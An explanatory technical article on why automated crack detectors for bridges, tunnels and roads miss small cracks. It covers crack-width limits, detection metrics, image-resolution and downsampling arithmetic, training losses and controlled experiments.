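# Reliability of automated crack detection in civil infrastructure inspection, and why small defects are missed

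## How software looks for cracks, and what counts as a small one

Automated crack detection uses software to find cracks in photographs or other sensor records of bridges, roads, tunnels and buildings. The core of this software is a detector, a trained model that reports where it finds cracks. Most detectors today are neural networks, programs that adjust a very large set of internal numbers until their output matches the cracks people have marked by hand in example images. Owners of structures want detectors because the established method, hands-on inspection from within arm's length of the surface, is slow and expensive and often requires closing a lane of traffic.

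Reported scores are high. Prakash, Debono and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Health Monitoring of Concrete Bridges Through Artificial Intelligence*, cite work in which machine learning identified cracks and fatigue in bridges with over 90% accuracy. But such a score is an average over the cracks in the test, and an engineer most needs to know which cracks the detector misses and whether they matter. Detectors tend to miss small cracks, so the average can't be used as the error rate for every crack. Human inspectors tend to miss them too, so the fair comparison is with inspectors' actual performance. How much the misses matter depends on what "small" means in millimetres and on where the crack is.

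### Width in concrete

Concrete is weak in tension, and loads, shrinkage, temperature changes or internal chemical reactions can crack it. The steel bars inside then carry the tension, so a fine crack in a reinforced beam is normal and usually doesn't threaten its strength. The concern is that cracks can help the steel rust. *Effect of cracks on chloride-induced corrosion of steel in concrete* (Boschmann Käthler, Angst and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Norwegian roads administration, describes cracks as shortcuts through the layer of concrete that covers the bars. Chloride from sea water or road salt, carbon dioxide, moisture and oxygen all reach the steel sooner through a crack.

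Engineers therefore judge a crack in concrete mainly by its width, the distance between its two faces at the surface. Designers check the width they calculate before construction against a limit. National annexes to Eurocode 2, the European standard for concrete structures, set these limits. One example is Greenland's *National Annex to Eurocode 2* (Ministry of Housing, Infrastructure and Outlying Districts, 2025), revised in June 2026. Inspectors sort the cracks they find into width classes, such as those in the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Structure Inspection Field Manual* (2024), updated for 2026. The table gives the limits and classes in millimetres, with the Wisconsin figures converted from inches.

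| | Ordinary reinforcement | Prestressed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland design limit: sea spray or de-icing salt, wet and dry by turns (bridge piers, edge beams) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Greenland design limit: airborne salt, or permanently under sea water | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Greenland design limit: damp but free of salt (outer walls, foundation piles in fresh water) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Wisconsin class "insignificant" | under 0.30 | under 0.10 |
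| Wisconsin class "moderate" | 0.30–1.27 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Wisconsin class "wide" | over 1.27 | over 0.23 |
| Wisconsin trigger for structural review: girders and pier caps, near midspan or supports | over 3.2 | over 0.8 |

In Wisconsin, a crack 0.25 mm wide is classed as insignificant in an ordinary reinforced concrete beam but wide in a prestressed one, where steel strands under tension squeeze the concrete to keep cracks closed. The state's transportation department warns that anything more than a tight crack in a prestressed beam can mean the strands are losing their bond with the concrete. A detector that missed everything under 0.3 mm would therefore matter little on the reinforced beam, but on the prestressed beam it would miss every moderate crack and the narrowest of the wide ones. Some inspection procedures start well above both widths. For example, a field protocol of the US Federal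 Highway Administration (FHWA) has inspectors mark and photograph individual cracks in reinforced concrete from 0.025 inches (0.64 mm) upwards.

A calculated crack width is not quite the same quantity as a measured one. Pérez Caldentey, Bellod Thomas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Serviceability Limit States According to the New Eurocode 2 Proposal* that the design value in the next version of the code is the width at the concrete surface and equals 1.7 times the expected mean. A beam designed right up to a 0.3 mm limit under that rule should have an average crack width of less than 0.2 mm. They did not expect the new version to be fully operational before 2027. On site, concrete crumbles along the edges of a crack and makes it look wider than it is, so Wisconsin inspectors have to record the true width behind the worn edge. A photograph taken from straight ahead mostly shows the worn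 edge.

The 0.3 mm threshold is not very firm. Boschmann Käthler and colleagues found general agreement that cracks can make corrosion happen sooner, but also signs that this effect fades with time. They concluded that nobody could yet give a general critical crack width. About 70% of the experiments they reviewed had run for less than three years, and only seven experiments had run for more than ten.

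A later field experiment supports this. In *Concluding destructive investigation of a nine-year-old marine-exposed cracked concrete panel* (2023), Geiker, Robuschi and colleagues cracked a concrete panel on purpose, left it in Danish sea water for nine years and then dug out the steel. Two cracks, 0.20–0.30 mm wide at the surface, crossed every bar, but the five ordinary bars had no corrosion. Two hollow bars full of instruments had rusted from the inside, perhaps because water got in along the cables. This was one panel of dense concrete with more than 75 mm of cover over the steel, so the result doesn't show that every 0.3 mm crack in a salted bridge deck is harmless.

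It does suggest that cover matters more than surface width. Thicker cover generally protects steel better, but it can also widen cracks at the surface. In beam tests that Pérez Caldentey and colleagues report, raising the cover from 32 to 82 mm doubled the largest crack width. The surroundings also matter. *Cracks beyond the limits* (2025) describes harbour slabs and caissons permanently under sea water where cracks wider than 0.3 mm did not call for repair, because too little oxygen reaches the steel to keep it rusting. The exception is a hollow structure with air inside, where corrosion in the outer cracks can progress quickly.

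So a missed narrow crack in ordinary reinforced concrete is often harmless, but width alone doesn't show which ones are. Besides rust, a chapter on crack width control from TU Delft cites liquid tightness, which matters for storage tanks regardless of the steel's condition. Some cracks are serious at any width. In Wisconsin, for example, any active shear crack (one caused by shear forces and still moving) triggers a structural review, whatever its size.

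### Length in steel

A fatigue crack in steel starts under repeated loading, often at a weld, and each passing truck can lengthen it a little. Its faces may be so close together that its width isn't a useful measure, so inspectors record its length along the surface instead.

Here too, cracks of the same size can be trivial or urgent, depending on the member. Under the rules of the Wisconsin Department of Transportation, a crack in a bending member needs a structural review if it is longer than 3 inches (76 mm) or has grown since the last inspection, unless something has arrested it, such as a hole drilled at its tip. In a nonredundant steel tension member, any unarrested crack needs a review, which a professional engineer must finish within 60 days. Such a member has no neighbour to take over its load, so its fracture could bring down part or all of the bridge. A 10 mm crack at a weld in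 the tension flange of a two-girder bridge therefore needs a review, while a 60 mm crack in one of many parallel beams may not.

The growth rule works only if someone found the crack at the last inspection and recorded its length, so it can't be applied to a crack that a detector missed at that inspection.

### From camera to report

Most automated systems begin with a camera, which may be on a drone, a vehicle or a tripod. The lens and the distance to the surface determine the resolution, the number of pixels per millimetre of surface. At 4 pixels per millimetre, each pixel covers 0.25 mm, about the width of the crack in the two Wisconsin beams. Motion blur, noise and uneven light obscure some of that detail.

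Software then cuts the picture into tiles or shrinks it to a size the network can take. DeepCrackAT, a network for cracks in masonry and concrete, works on images of only 224 by 224 pixels. A detection network gives each tile, region or pixel a confidence score for the presence of a crack. The program keeps those that score above a cut-off and joins them together. It may also measure them before sending the result to an engineer or straight into a database.

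Cameras record only the surface. For defects inside concrete, Prakash and colleagues list infrared thermography, which maps surface temperature, and ground-penetrating radar. For steel, they list ultrasonic testing and acoustic emission, which detects the stress waves a crack gives off as it grows. Trained models can analyze data from these methods as well as images.

What comes out of a detector takes one of three forms, as Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, in *Deep Learning for Automated Crack Recognition*, set out in 2025:

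- a label for a whole image or patch, crack or no crack;
- a box around each crack;
- a mask, which marks every pixel as crack or background (segmentation).

A label takes little work to produce but locates the crack only to within the patch. A box adds position and a rough extent, but a thin diagonal crack fills very little of its box. Software can measure width only from a mask, for instance as the shortest distance between the crack's two edges or as the crack's area divided by its length. Errors in the mask carry over into both measurements. At 0.25 mm per pixel, one extra pixel on each side makes a 0.25 mm crack measure 0.75 mm, which moves it from insignificant to moderate in ordinary reinforced concrete.

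Most studies do not measure cracks at all, according to Rostami and colleagues. They describe an early segmentation network that scored 90% for tracing the paths of cracks but failed to give their dimensions because its masks contained too much crack-like noise. They also describe a system for panoramic photographs in which one network labels the tiles and a second draws masks only on tiles with a positive label. This saves computation, but a faint crack that the first network misses never reaches the second.

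### Misses, false alarms and the usual scores

An invented example is enough to define the scores. A photograph of a concrete wall measures 4,000 by 2,500 pixels, at 0.25 mm per pixel. The wall has ten cracks, each 100 mm long. Five are 2.25 mm wide and cover 18,000 pixels in total. The other five are 0.25 mm (one pixel) wide and cover 2,000 pixels in total.

The detector reports eight cracks. Six are real: all five wide ones and one narrow one. The other two, a stain and the edge of a joint, are false alarms. The four narrow cracks it did not report are misses. Recall is the share of real cracks that the detector finds, here 6 of 10. Precision is the share of reported cracks that are real, here 6 of 8.

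Researchers who work with masks usually count pixels instead. Suppose the detector marks 20,000 pixels as crack, 17,000 of them correctly. The other 3,000 lie on the stain, on the joint and along the edges of real cracks.

| | Counting cracks | Counting pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Really there | 10 | 20,000 |
| Reported | 8 | 20,000 |
| Reported and really there | 6 | 17,000 |
| Recall | 60% | 85% |
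| Precision | 75% | 85% |

The same output has a recall of 85% when measured by pixels and 60% when measured by cracks. Wide cracks contain 90% of the crack pixels, so they largely determine the pixel score. Recall for narrow cracks alone is 20%.

Two further scores combine recall and precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true crack regions, divided by the total area they cover. Here that is 17,000 pixels out of 23,000, or 74%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 85% here. IoU is lower than F1 for any imperfect mask that overlaps the true crack, so comparing one paper's F1 with another paper's IoU is misleading.

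Accuracy, the share of all pixels that the detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless for judging a crack detector. The example detector gets 6,000 of 10 million pixels wrong, which makes it 99.94% accurate. A detector that reported no cracks at all would still be 99.8% accurate, because only 0.2% of the pixels show cracks.

All these numbers depend on the decision threshold, the confidence above which a detector's output counts as a reported crack. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, and the detector finds two more of the narrow cracks but also raises five more false alarms. Recall rises from 60% to 80% and precision falls from 75% to 53%, or 8 right out of 15, even though the network hasn't changed. An operator who is worried about missing cracks will choose a low threshold and spend hours checking false alarms, so a buyer can learn very little from a recall figure without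 its precision and threshold.

Precision also depends on how common cracks are. Prakash and colleagues warn that errors can be especially misleading where damage is rare. In the example, adding nine more photographs of sound wall, each with two false alarms at the original threshold, leaves recall at 60% but lowers precision to 23%, because only 6 of the 26 reports are now real. This effect does not show up in a test set where every picture contains a crack.

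### The chance of finding a crack of a given size

In the example, cracks were split into wide and narrow, and recall was 100% for one group and 20% for the other. A probability-of-detection (PoD) curve shows the chance that an inspection method finds a crack at every crack size. It applies equally to a software detector, an ultrasonic probe or a person with a torch. Size usually means width for cracks in concrete and length for fatigue cracks in steel.

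Suppose testers show a detector a few hundred cracks of known width. It finds about one in ten of those 0.1 mm wide, half of those at 0.2 mm, four in five at 0.3 mm, nine in ten at 0.4 mm and nearly all beyond 0.6 mm. A statistician fits an S-shaped curve to the hits and misses, and engineers read two crack sizes off it. The size found with 50% probability, called a50 (*a* stands for crack size), is 0.2 mm, and the size found with 90% probability, a90, is 0.4 mm. The strictest of the Greenland limits for ordinary reinforcement is 0.2 mm, so this detector would miss half of the cracks exactly that wide.

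The curve is estimated from a sample, and a different few hundred cracks would have given a slightly different curve. To allow for that, statisticians draw a second, lower curve, the lower 95% confidence bound. If this lower curve reaches 90% at 0.5 mm, then a90/95 is 0.5 mm, which is a more conservative figure than a90. With fewer test cracks, a90/95 is larger, even if the detector is just as good. For example, a detector that truly finds 90% of cracks of a single size would find 29 out of 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). Finding all 29 is therefore just enough to support a claim of 90% detection with 95% confidence, while finding 10 out of 10 is not enough.

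The detector in the example finds some 0.1 mm cracks, so none of these sizes is the smallest crack that the method can find. It still misses one in ten cracks at 0.4 mm. The PoD curve leaves out false alarms. A detector that reported a crack at every spot on the wall would have a perfect curve, so a PoD result needs a false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold.

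## Why a narrow crack leaves little signal in an image: the calculation

Much of a detector's weakness with small cracks can be explained with arithmetic. Suppose a concrete wall has two cracks, one 0.2 mm wide and the other 1 mm wide, and both are 60 grey levels darker than the surrounding concrete on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Real cracks vary in contrast, but using a fixed value makes it easy to see how much contrast remains after each step between the wall and the detector's output.

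### From the wall to the pixel

Each pixel of a camera collects light from a narrow cone. If θ is the angle of that cone in radians and d is the distance to the surface in millimetres, one pixel covers θd millimetres of wall. The resolution in pixels per millimetre is therefore

r = 1/(θd).

*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and gives θ = 0.000125 as one example. The angle θ equals the pixel spacing on the sensor divided by the lens's focal length, so pixels 0.004 mm apart behind a 32 mm lens would produce this value. From 3 m away, each pixel of such a camera covers 0.375 mm of wall.

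Distance alone is a poor guide to resolution. The drone in *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) flew 5 m from the bridge, yet each pixel covered only 0.1–0.2 mm. For comparison, normal eyesight can separate details about 0.0003 radians apart, which is roughly 0.2 mm at arm's length and 0.9 mm at 3 m.

A pixel records the average brightness of the patch it covers. At 0.375 mm per pixel, the 0.2 mm crack fills at most 53% of a pixel's width, so it darkens the pixel by at most 53% of 60, or 32 grey levels. If the crack runs along the border between two columns of pixels, each column may darken by only 16 levels. The 1 mm crack is 2.7 pixels wide, so it always fills at least one pixel completely and keeps its full contrast of 60.

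### Shrinking the picture

Networks rarely process photographs at full size. Kompanets and colleagues' network first resizes every image to 1,500 pixels on its longest side, down from 4,608 for their largest photographs. In *Inspect Any Crack*, Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026) resized their training images, some of them equally large, to 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows how such reductions affect the two cracks, assuming that each new pixel is the simple average of the old ones it replaces.

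| Longest side of the image, in pixels | Wall covered by one pixel | Darkening from the 0.2 mm crack | Darkening from the 1 mm crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,608 (original) | 0.375 mm | 32 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 1.15 mm | 10 | 52 |
| 512 | 3.4 mm | 4 | 18 |
| 256 | 6.75 mm | 2 | 9 |

Going from 4,608 to 1,500 pixels costs the narrow crack two thirds of its remaining contrast and the wide crack only about an eighth.

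Common methods for shrinking an image don't average the old pixels evenly. Plain bicubic interpolation, for instance, gives most weight to the old pixels nearest the centre of the new one, so a narrow crack comes out fairly dark in some places and almost vanishes in others. In *Two-stage fatigue crack detection framework with crack-preserving downsampler*, Kompanets, Duits and colleagues (2026) concluded that standard methods can be a poor choice for fatigue cracks because these cracks are so narrow at the surface, and they designed a method that preserves cracks better.

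Images are shrunk to reduce computation. Rostami and colleagues point out that going from 256 to 1,024 pixels a side means processing 16 times as many pixels. The main alternative is to cut the image into tiles. *Morphology-Decoupled Segmentation for Multiple Tunnel Defects Under Complex Environments* (2026) warns that shrinking every image to 512 by 512 pixels can leave thin cracks less than a pixel wide. Its method cuts the largest images into overlapping tiles 768 pixels wide. Fitting such a tile into 512 pixels shrinks it by a factor of 1.5, while the whole 4,608-pixel photograph would shrink by a factor of 9. With tiling, the 0.2 mm crack would darken its pixels by 21 grey levels instead of 4.

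*Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Cracks Detection in Bridge Girders using Feature Pyramid Networks* (2024) reports that images of steel box girders could be shrunk without lowering segmentation accuracy. This is consistent with the table if the cracks were still about a pixel wide afterwards. Overall accuracy would also barely change if a few hairline cracks disappeared.

### Blur

All these figures assume a sharp photograph. Li and colleagues blurred some of their detector's training images by 3–7 pixels to imitate a moving drone. Blur at right angles to the 0.2 mm crack reduces its contrast in the original photograph from 32 to 11 at 3 pixels and to 5 at 7 pixels. The same blur leaves the 1 mm crack with a contrast of about 51 and 23, respectively. Movement along a crack reduces its contrast little except at the ends, while poor focus spreads the darkness in every direction.

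A drone drifting sideways at 1 m per second moves 1 mm during an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second. This smears the darkness of the 0.2 mm crack over 1 mm of wall and leaves a contrast of at most 12 grey levels, even if a better lens lets each pixel cover less wall. The drone must drift slower than 0.2 m per second to keep the smear below 0.2 mm at that exposure.

The losses from blur and from shrinking the image partly overlap, because averaging three pixels changes them much less when blur has already mixed them.

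### Why length helps

A single pixel that is 10 grey levels too dark means nothing on concrete, but a long row of them does. Let each of n pixels along a line be darker than the background by c on average, and let each also vary at random by about s (its standard deviation), independently of its neighbours. Added up along the line, the darkness grows to nc while the random part grows only to s√n. The signal-to-noise ratio of the whole line is therefore

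c√n / s.

A crack 0.2 mm wide and 10 mm long covers 27 pixels of the original photograph. With noise of 20 grey levels, its ratio is 32 × √27 / 20, or 8.3.

Whether a ratio of 8.3 is enough depends on how many lines the software tests, since among millions of candidates some will look dark by chance. *On Detection of Faint Edges in Noisy Images* (Ofir, Galun and colleagues, 2017) derives the threshold. If the software tests K lines and accepts a probability δ of at least one false line in a picture of pure noise, the ratio has to exceed about √(2 ln(K/δ)). The paper's method for straight edges tests roughly eight candidates of each length per pixel. For a photograph of 4,608 by 3,456 pixels and δ = 0.5, the threshold is 6.2, so the short, narrow crack is above it.

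The crack fails the test once the image is shrunk to 1,500 pixels. Its contrast is then 10, and it covers only 9 pixels. Averaging also lowers the noise from 20 to 6.5, but the ratio is still only 4.7, below the threshold of 5.8, which has barely changed. A crack of the same width but 100 mm long has a ratio of 15 and passes easily, as does a crack 1 mm wide and only 10 mm long, with a ratio of about 24.

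For any crack narrower than a pixel, the contrast is the full contrast C times the crack width w times the resolution r, and the number of pixels is the crack length L times r. Putting these into the formula gives

C · w · √L · r^1.5 / s.

The ratio is proportional to the crack's width and to the square root of its length, so a crack half as wide must be four times as long to stand out equally well. Short, narrow cracks therefore stand out least. Halving the camera's distance doubles r and multiplies the ratio by 2.8.

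Le Hégarat-Mascle, Aldea and Vandoni (2018), in *Efficient Evaluation of the Number of False Alarm Criterion*, applied similar reasoning to crack detection. Their program takes an image in which every pixel is either marked or unmarked and looks for straight strips with too many marked pixels to be an accident. It accepts a strip only if chance would produce at most one equally striking strip in the whole search.

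A hypothetical example shows how strongly this favours length. Suppose 5% of all pixels are marked at random and there are 100 million candidate strips of each length. Chance alone would produce about 6,400 strips of 10 pixels with at least half their pixels marked, but practically no such strips of 100 pixels.

Real cracks curve, which weakens the argument. The number of possible curved paths grows exponentially with length, and some will pass from one dark speck to the next by chance. Ofir and colleagues proved that if a path can change direction at every pixel, even pure noise contains paths of any length with an average filter response of about 0.4 times the noise level. Edges fainter than a floor of this kind can't be found reliably, however long they are. Cracks change direction less freely, so their detectability falls between that of a straight line and this worst case.

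Neural networks use the same pixels as these tests, though they don't run the tests explicitly. When the crack itself is too faint for the tests to detect, a network can do better only by using other clues, such as a rust stain beside it.

### Where the idealisation fails

Noise on concrete is correlated between neighbouring pixels because pores, grains of aggregate and formwork marks each cover several pixels. Adding up more pixels along the line therefore helps less than the formula predicts, and shrinking the image doesn't average such texture away either. If the noise had stayed at 20 in the 1,500-pixel image, the ratio for the 0.2 mm crack would have been 1.5 at a length of 10 mm and 4.9 at 100 mm, both below the threshold.

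Contrast also varies along a crack. Dirt can darken a crack, and pale mineral deposits can hide it. Worn edges make a crack easier to find, though they also make its measured width unreliable.

A high signal-to-noise ratio shows only that there is a line, which may not be a crack. Joints, cable shadows and the edges of stains are also long and dark, and many stand out more than a hairline crack. According to Li and colleagues, software confuses scratches, water stains and the natural texture of bridge decks with early cracks. Kompanets and colleagues found that dark lines were their detector's most common false alarms on steel bridges.

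Telling a crack from a shadow takes finer detail, such as ragged edges, forks and small changes of direction, and a crack half a pixel wide shows very little of it. An operator who wants few false alarms then has to raise the decision threshold, which removes faint cracks along with the shadows.

### Inside the network

The network then reduces the image further. Its first layers apply small filters, each producing a map of how strongly a pattern appears at every position. Between groups of layers, pooling merges each two-by-two block of positions into one, usually by keeping the largest of the four values. Four rounds of pooling reduce a map from 512 positions wide to 32, so each remaining position corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of the input. At 0.375 mm per pixel, that is a square of wall 6 mm wide. A crack one pixel wide running straight across this square fills about 6% of it.

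Pooling lets later layers take in a large area at once, which helps them tell a crack from a joint. Designers usually increase the number of maps as the maps get smaller, so some fine detail survives in coded form. But where pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, the response to a faint crack survives only if no speck in the same block produces a stronger one. *Bridging the Geometry Mismatch* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated reductions in map size also shift thin structures by fractions of a pixel.

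The second half of the network enlarges the small maps to produce a mask. In U-Net, a widely used design, skip connections restore detail by copying the fine maps from the first half and joining them to the enlarged coarse maps of the same size. The network can then use the coarse maps to find roughly where a crack is likely and the fine maps to trace its edges.

Fine maps also contain the texture of the concrete, so Bai and colleagues keep fine detail only where the coarse map supports a connected structure. This should reduce false alarms, but it could also remove a hairline crack that does not appear in the coarse map.

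Other networks divide the image into square patches and encode each patch as a whole, which has a similar effect to pooling. *DROA-CLIPSeg* (2026), a method for thin cracks in poor light, acknowledges that its first mask may lose fine detail in this way and adds a refinement step. Because that step works only from the enlarged coarse mask, it can sharpen a crack and close small gaps, but it can't use the photograph directly to recover a crack missing from that mask. Skip connections carry finer detail forward, but only from the image that entered the network, so they can't restore detail lost when the photograph was shrunk beforehand.

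### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the hand-drawn mask. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each pixel's correct label, averaged over the image.

The trouble with this average is class imbalance, meaning that there is far more background than crack. In OmniCrack30k, a collection of about 30,000 crack images, crack pixels make up 1.9% of each image on average, according to Rostami and colleagues. A network that rated every pixel as 50% likely to be crack would have a loss of 0.693. One that rated every pixel as 1.9% likely would have a loss of 0.094. The second network would achieve 86% of the possible reduction in loss without locating any cracks.

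Dice loss reduces this problem by ignoring correctly classified background. It is one minus the Dice score, which is the same quantity as the F1 score counted in pixels:

Dice = 2 × correct crack pixels / (pixels marked as crack + true crack pixels).

Rostami and colleagues trained their network on a combination of cross-entropy and Dice loss.

Dice loss still gives more weight to large cracks than to small ones. Suppose an image contains a wide crack of 5,000 pixels and a hairline crack of 100 pixels, and the network marks the first perfectly but misses the second. Its Dice score is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99, so finding the hairline would add only 0.01. If the network had also wrongly marked 100 pixels along the edges of the wide crack, removing them would add about as much, so training would not favour finding the hairline over correcting those edges.

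*blob loss* (Kofler, Shit and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis. The Dice score between two masks that differ by one whole lesion is 0.98, although a single lesion can change a patient's treatment.

How much a missed hairline crack lowers the Dice score depends on what else is in the image. If the hairline is the only crack in its tile and the software computes the loss separately for each tile, missing it gives a Dice score of zero. Cutting training images into tiles can therefore strengthen the training signal from small cracks as well as preserve their contrast.

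Low contrast makes the problem worse. In the example, marking 100 pixels of shadow as a crack carries the same 0.01 penalty as missing a real hairline of 100 pixels. Marking a faint line therefore reduces the expected penalty only if the line is more likely than not to be a crack. If most faint lines in the training images are texture or shadows, and the network can't distinguish them from cracks, training pushes it to leave all faint lines unmarked.

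The Tversky loss changes this balance by weighting the two kinds of error separately. Salehi, Erdogmus and Gholipour (2017), in *Tversky loss function for image segmentation using 3D fully convolutional deep networks*, use one minus the score

correct / (correct + α × false alarms + β × misses),

with all three quantities counted in pixels. If α and β are both 0.5, this is the Dice score. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, missing the hairline costs 0.014 and falsely marking 100 pixels costs 0.006, so marking a faint line pays as soon as it is about 30% likely to be a crack.

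Salehi and colleagues tested several weightings on brain scans of 15 people, in which healthy tissue typically outnumbers lesions by more than 500 to 1. Going from equal weights to β = 0.7 raised recall from 50% to 57% and the Dice score from 53% to 56%. At β = 0.9 recall reached 66%, but the Dice score fell to 46% as false alarms increased. The network with equal weights missed every lesion in one patient who had very few.

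Tversky loss makes a network more likely to mark doubtful pixels of any kind. It gives the hairline little extra weight, since missing it still adds only 0.014 to the loss. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence, doesn't target size either. In the drone study by Li and colleagues, it did not raise the F1 score when used on its own.

Kofler and colleagues correct for object size by computing a separate loss for each object and averaging the results. In the example, the wide crack would score 1 and the hairline 0, so finding the hairline would raise the average from 0.5 to 1. They added this average to the ordinary loss and found that doing so improved the detection of separate lesions and other small structures in medical images.

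But the gains for the smallest objects can be slight. Kundu, Kofler and colleagues (2026), in *Instance Awareness of Multi-class Semantic Segmentation Loss Functions*, scored networks on brain tumours with a measure that combines detection and overlap. For the smallest tumour regions, the per-object loss raised the score only from 0.23 to 0.24. A cruder method, which weights each point in the scan by the inverse of its object's size, lowered it to 0.04.

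These methods treat everything that is connected as one object, so a hairline crack branching off a wide one would count as part of the wide crack. The network could still miss the hairline crack with almost no penalty.

All these losses also depend on correct hand-drawn masks. Kofler and colleagues note that people tend to overlook tiny structures, and that in one set of microscope images the annotators at first missed 29% of the very small tumours. If the people marking an image overlook a hairline crack, its pixels count as background in the loss, and a network that detects the crack is penalised for a false alarm.

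## Controlled experiments on crack size, camera distance and training

A detector may miss a small crack because the image shows too little of it, or because the network learned in training to ignore faint lines. Counting misses doesn't show which cause is responsible. For that, researchers need to know where every crack is and change one factor at a time, which photographs from real inspections seldom allow. For example, some of the steel-bridge photographs that Kompanets and colleagues used show inspectors' marks at the crack tips, and a network could learn to detect the marks. Other researchers have therefore simulated cracks, measured cracks with calipers or blurred sharp photographs.

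### Small cracks in simulated plates

*Wave based damage detection in solid structures using artificial neural networks* (Wuttke, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) simulated both the structure and its cracks. A pulse started at the edge of a small square plate, and 81 virtual sensors recorded how the plate moved over 2,000 time steps. A crack reflects part of the wave and leaves a shadow behind it. A network was trained to locate the crack on a grid of 16 by 16 cells from these recordings. It was trained on 3,040 plates and tested on another 320.

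The two versions that Wuttke and colleagues recommend were correct on 77% and 76% of the test plates, where a correct prediction is one with an IoU above about 0.5 between the predicted and true cells. Most of the poor predictions were for tiny cracks, with size measured as the share of the plate that the crack covers. This mostly reflects length, because the cracks are all thin lines. Accuracy passed 90% when cracks covering less than 0.3% of the plate were excluded, and reached 95% when the cutoff was raised to 0.4%.

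This experiment didn't use a camera, so blur and pixel size can't be why small cracks were missed. The model may have had too few small cracks to learn from, since they made up a smaller share of the training set than of the test set. The labels may also be a reason, because Wuttke and colleagues reduced the simulation's map of each crack from 100 by 100 pixels to 16 by 16 cells before training.

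A shortage of small cracks in the training data probably isn't the whole explanation. Crack lengths ranged from almost zero to half the side of the plate. If they were spread evenly, about 40% of the roughly 1,500 training plates with fully random cracks would have had cracks shorter than a fifth of the side. That would be about 600 examples, which is fewer than ideal but still a fair number.

The coarse grid could cause more errors. Each cell covers 39 pixels of the fine map, and a crack one pixel wide running straight across a cell fills only 16% of it, so whether the cell counts as cracked depends on how the program rounds.

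The grid also makes the score harsher for short cracks. A crack 20 pixels long passes through about four cells. If the network puts two of the four in the wrong place, the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33, and the plate counts as a failure. A crack 50 pixels long passes through about nine cells, and the same two mistakes leave an IoU of 7/11, or 0.64, so the plate passes. Some of the failures may therefore be small cracks that the network found but placed slightly wrong.

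The physics may also contribute. Each cell is a tenth of a wavelength wide, so a 20-pixel crack is about a third of a wavelength long, and an obstacle that short disturbs the wave less than a longer one.

Wuttke and colleagues found that the network did badly on small cracks, but their experiment does not establish the cause. They did not retrain the network with equal numbers of cracks of every size, or separately with the fine labels, which would show how much each explanation matters.

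### Cracks one voxel wide

The main counterexample comes from computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray images into a three-dimensional image. Barisin, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for segmenting cracks in 3d images of concrete*, compared eight methods of finding cracks in such images. Because marking every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) by hand would be impractical, they inserted artificial cracks 1, 3 or 5 voxels wide into CT scans of real concrete. They gave the cracks the grey values of air pores in the same scans and slightly blurred the edges.

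The table shows the mean F1 score, counted in voxels, for the three best methods. The random forest classifies each voxel by a vote among 100 decision trees. Percolation is a hand-written method that starts from a dark voxel and adds dark neighbours to it.

| Method | 1 voxel wide | 3 voxels wide | 5 voxels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (3D U-Net) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
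| Percolation, tuned for recall | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The other five methods, all hand-written, failed on the thinnest cracks, perhaps because they couldn't distinguish these cracks from noise or the texture of the concrete. But the neural network did slightly better on cracks 1 voxel wide than on those 5 voxels wide, and its median precision and recall on the thinnest cracks were both above 0.91, so thinness alone doesn't make a crack hard to find.

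The network had several advantages. Its labels were exact because the same program drew the cracks and the labels. Barisin and colleagues trained a separate network for each crack width, so wide cracks could not outweigh thin ones in the loss. They also weighted the loss so that crack and background counted equally overall. With one flat crack, 1 voxel wide, across a cube 256 voxels wide, each crack voxel would count 255 times as much as a background voxel. All the scans showed the same type of concrete.

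The weighted loss and the network's ability to learn its own filters probably helped. Exact labels and separate training can't fully explain the result, because the random forest had both and still dropped to 0.80.

The test cracks were also easier to detect than their width suggests. A crack that fills a whole voxel keeps most of its contrast, whereas the hairline cracks that are hard to detect in photographs are often narrower than a pixel. The test cracks also ran through the whole cube, giving the network thousands of dark voxels to connect. The result is weak evidence of how well the network would detect a crack half a voxel wide or only a few voxels long.

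This approach would also be difficult to use on a real structure. An inspector doesn't know a crack's width before finding it, so can't choose the right network in advance. Barisin and colleagues also note that real cracks change width as they run through concrete. Every test image contained at least one crack, so the precision figures don't measure how often the network would raise a false alarm in uncracked concrete.

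### One crack from eleven distances

In the *Inspect Any Crack* experiments, Rostami and colleagues photographed one concrete crack, 1.5 mm wide by caliper, with a phone at eleven distances from 10 to 120 cm. Their network marked the crack in each photograph, and the software measured the width of the mask at the same point every time. The table gives seven of the eleven results. The two columns in pixels are the widths in millimetres divided by the millimetres per pixel.

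| Distance | Wall covered by one pixel | True width in pixels | Measured width | Measured width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.036 mm | 42 | 1.50 mm | 42 |
| 30 cm | 0.076 mm | 20 | 1.52 mm | 20 |
| 40 cm | 0.101 mm | 15 | 2.02 mm | 20 |
| 60 cm | 0.152 mm | 10 | 3.39 mm | 22 |
| 80 cm | 0.202 mm | 7 | 3.98 mm | 20 |
| 100 cm | 0.253 mm | 6 | 5.76 mm | 23 |
| 120 cm | 0.303 mm | 5 | 6.06 mm | 20 |

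At 120 cm, the network's mask also covered only part of the crack and was broken into four pieces. A distant camera therefore made the crack look shorter and much wider than it was. On a Wisconsin girder near midspan, the 3.39 mm width measured from 60 cm would trigger a structural review, even though the actual crack was less than half that wide.

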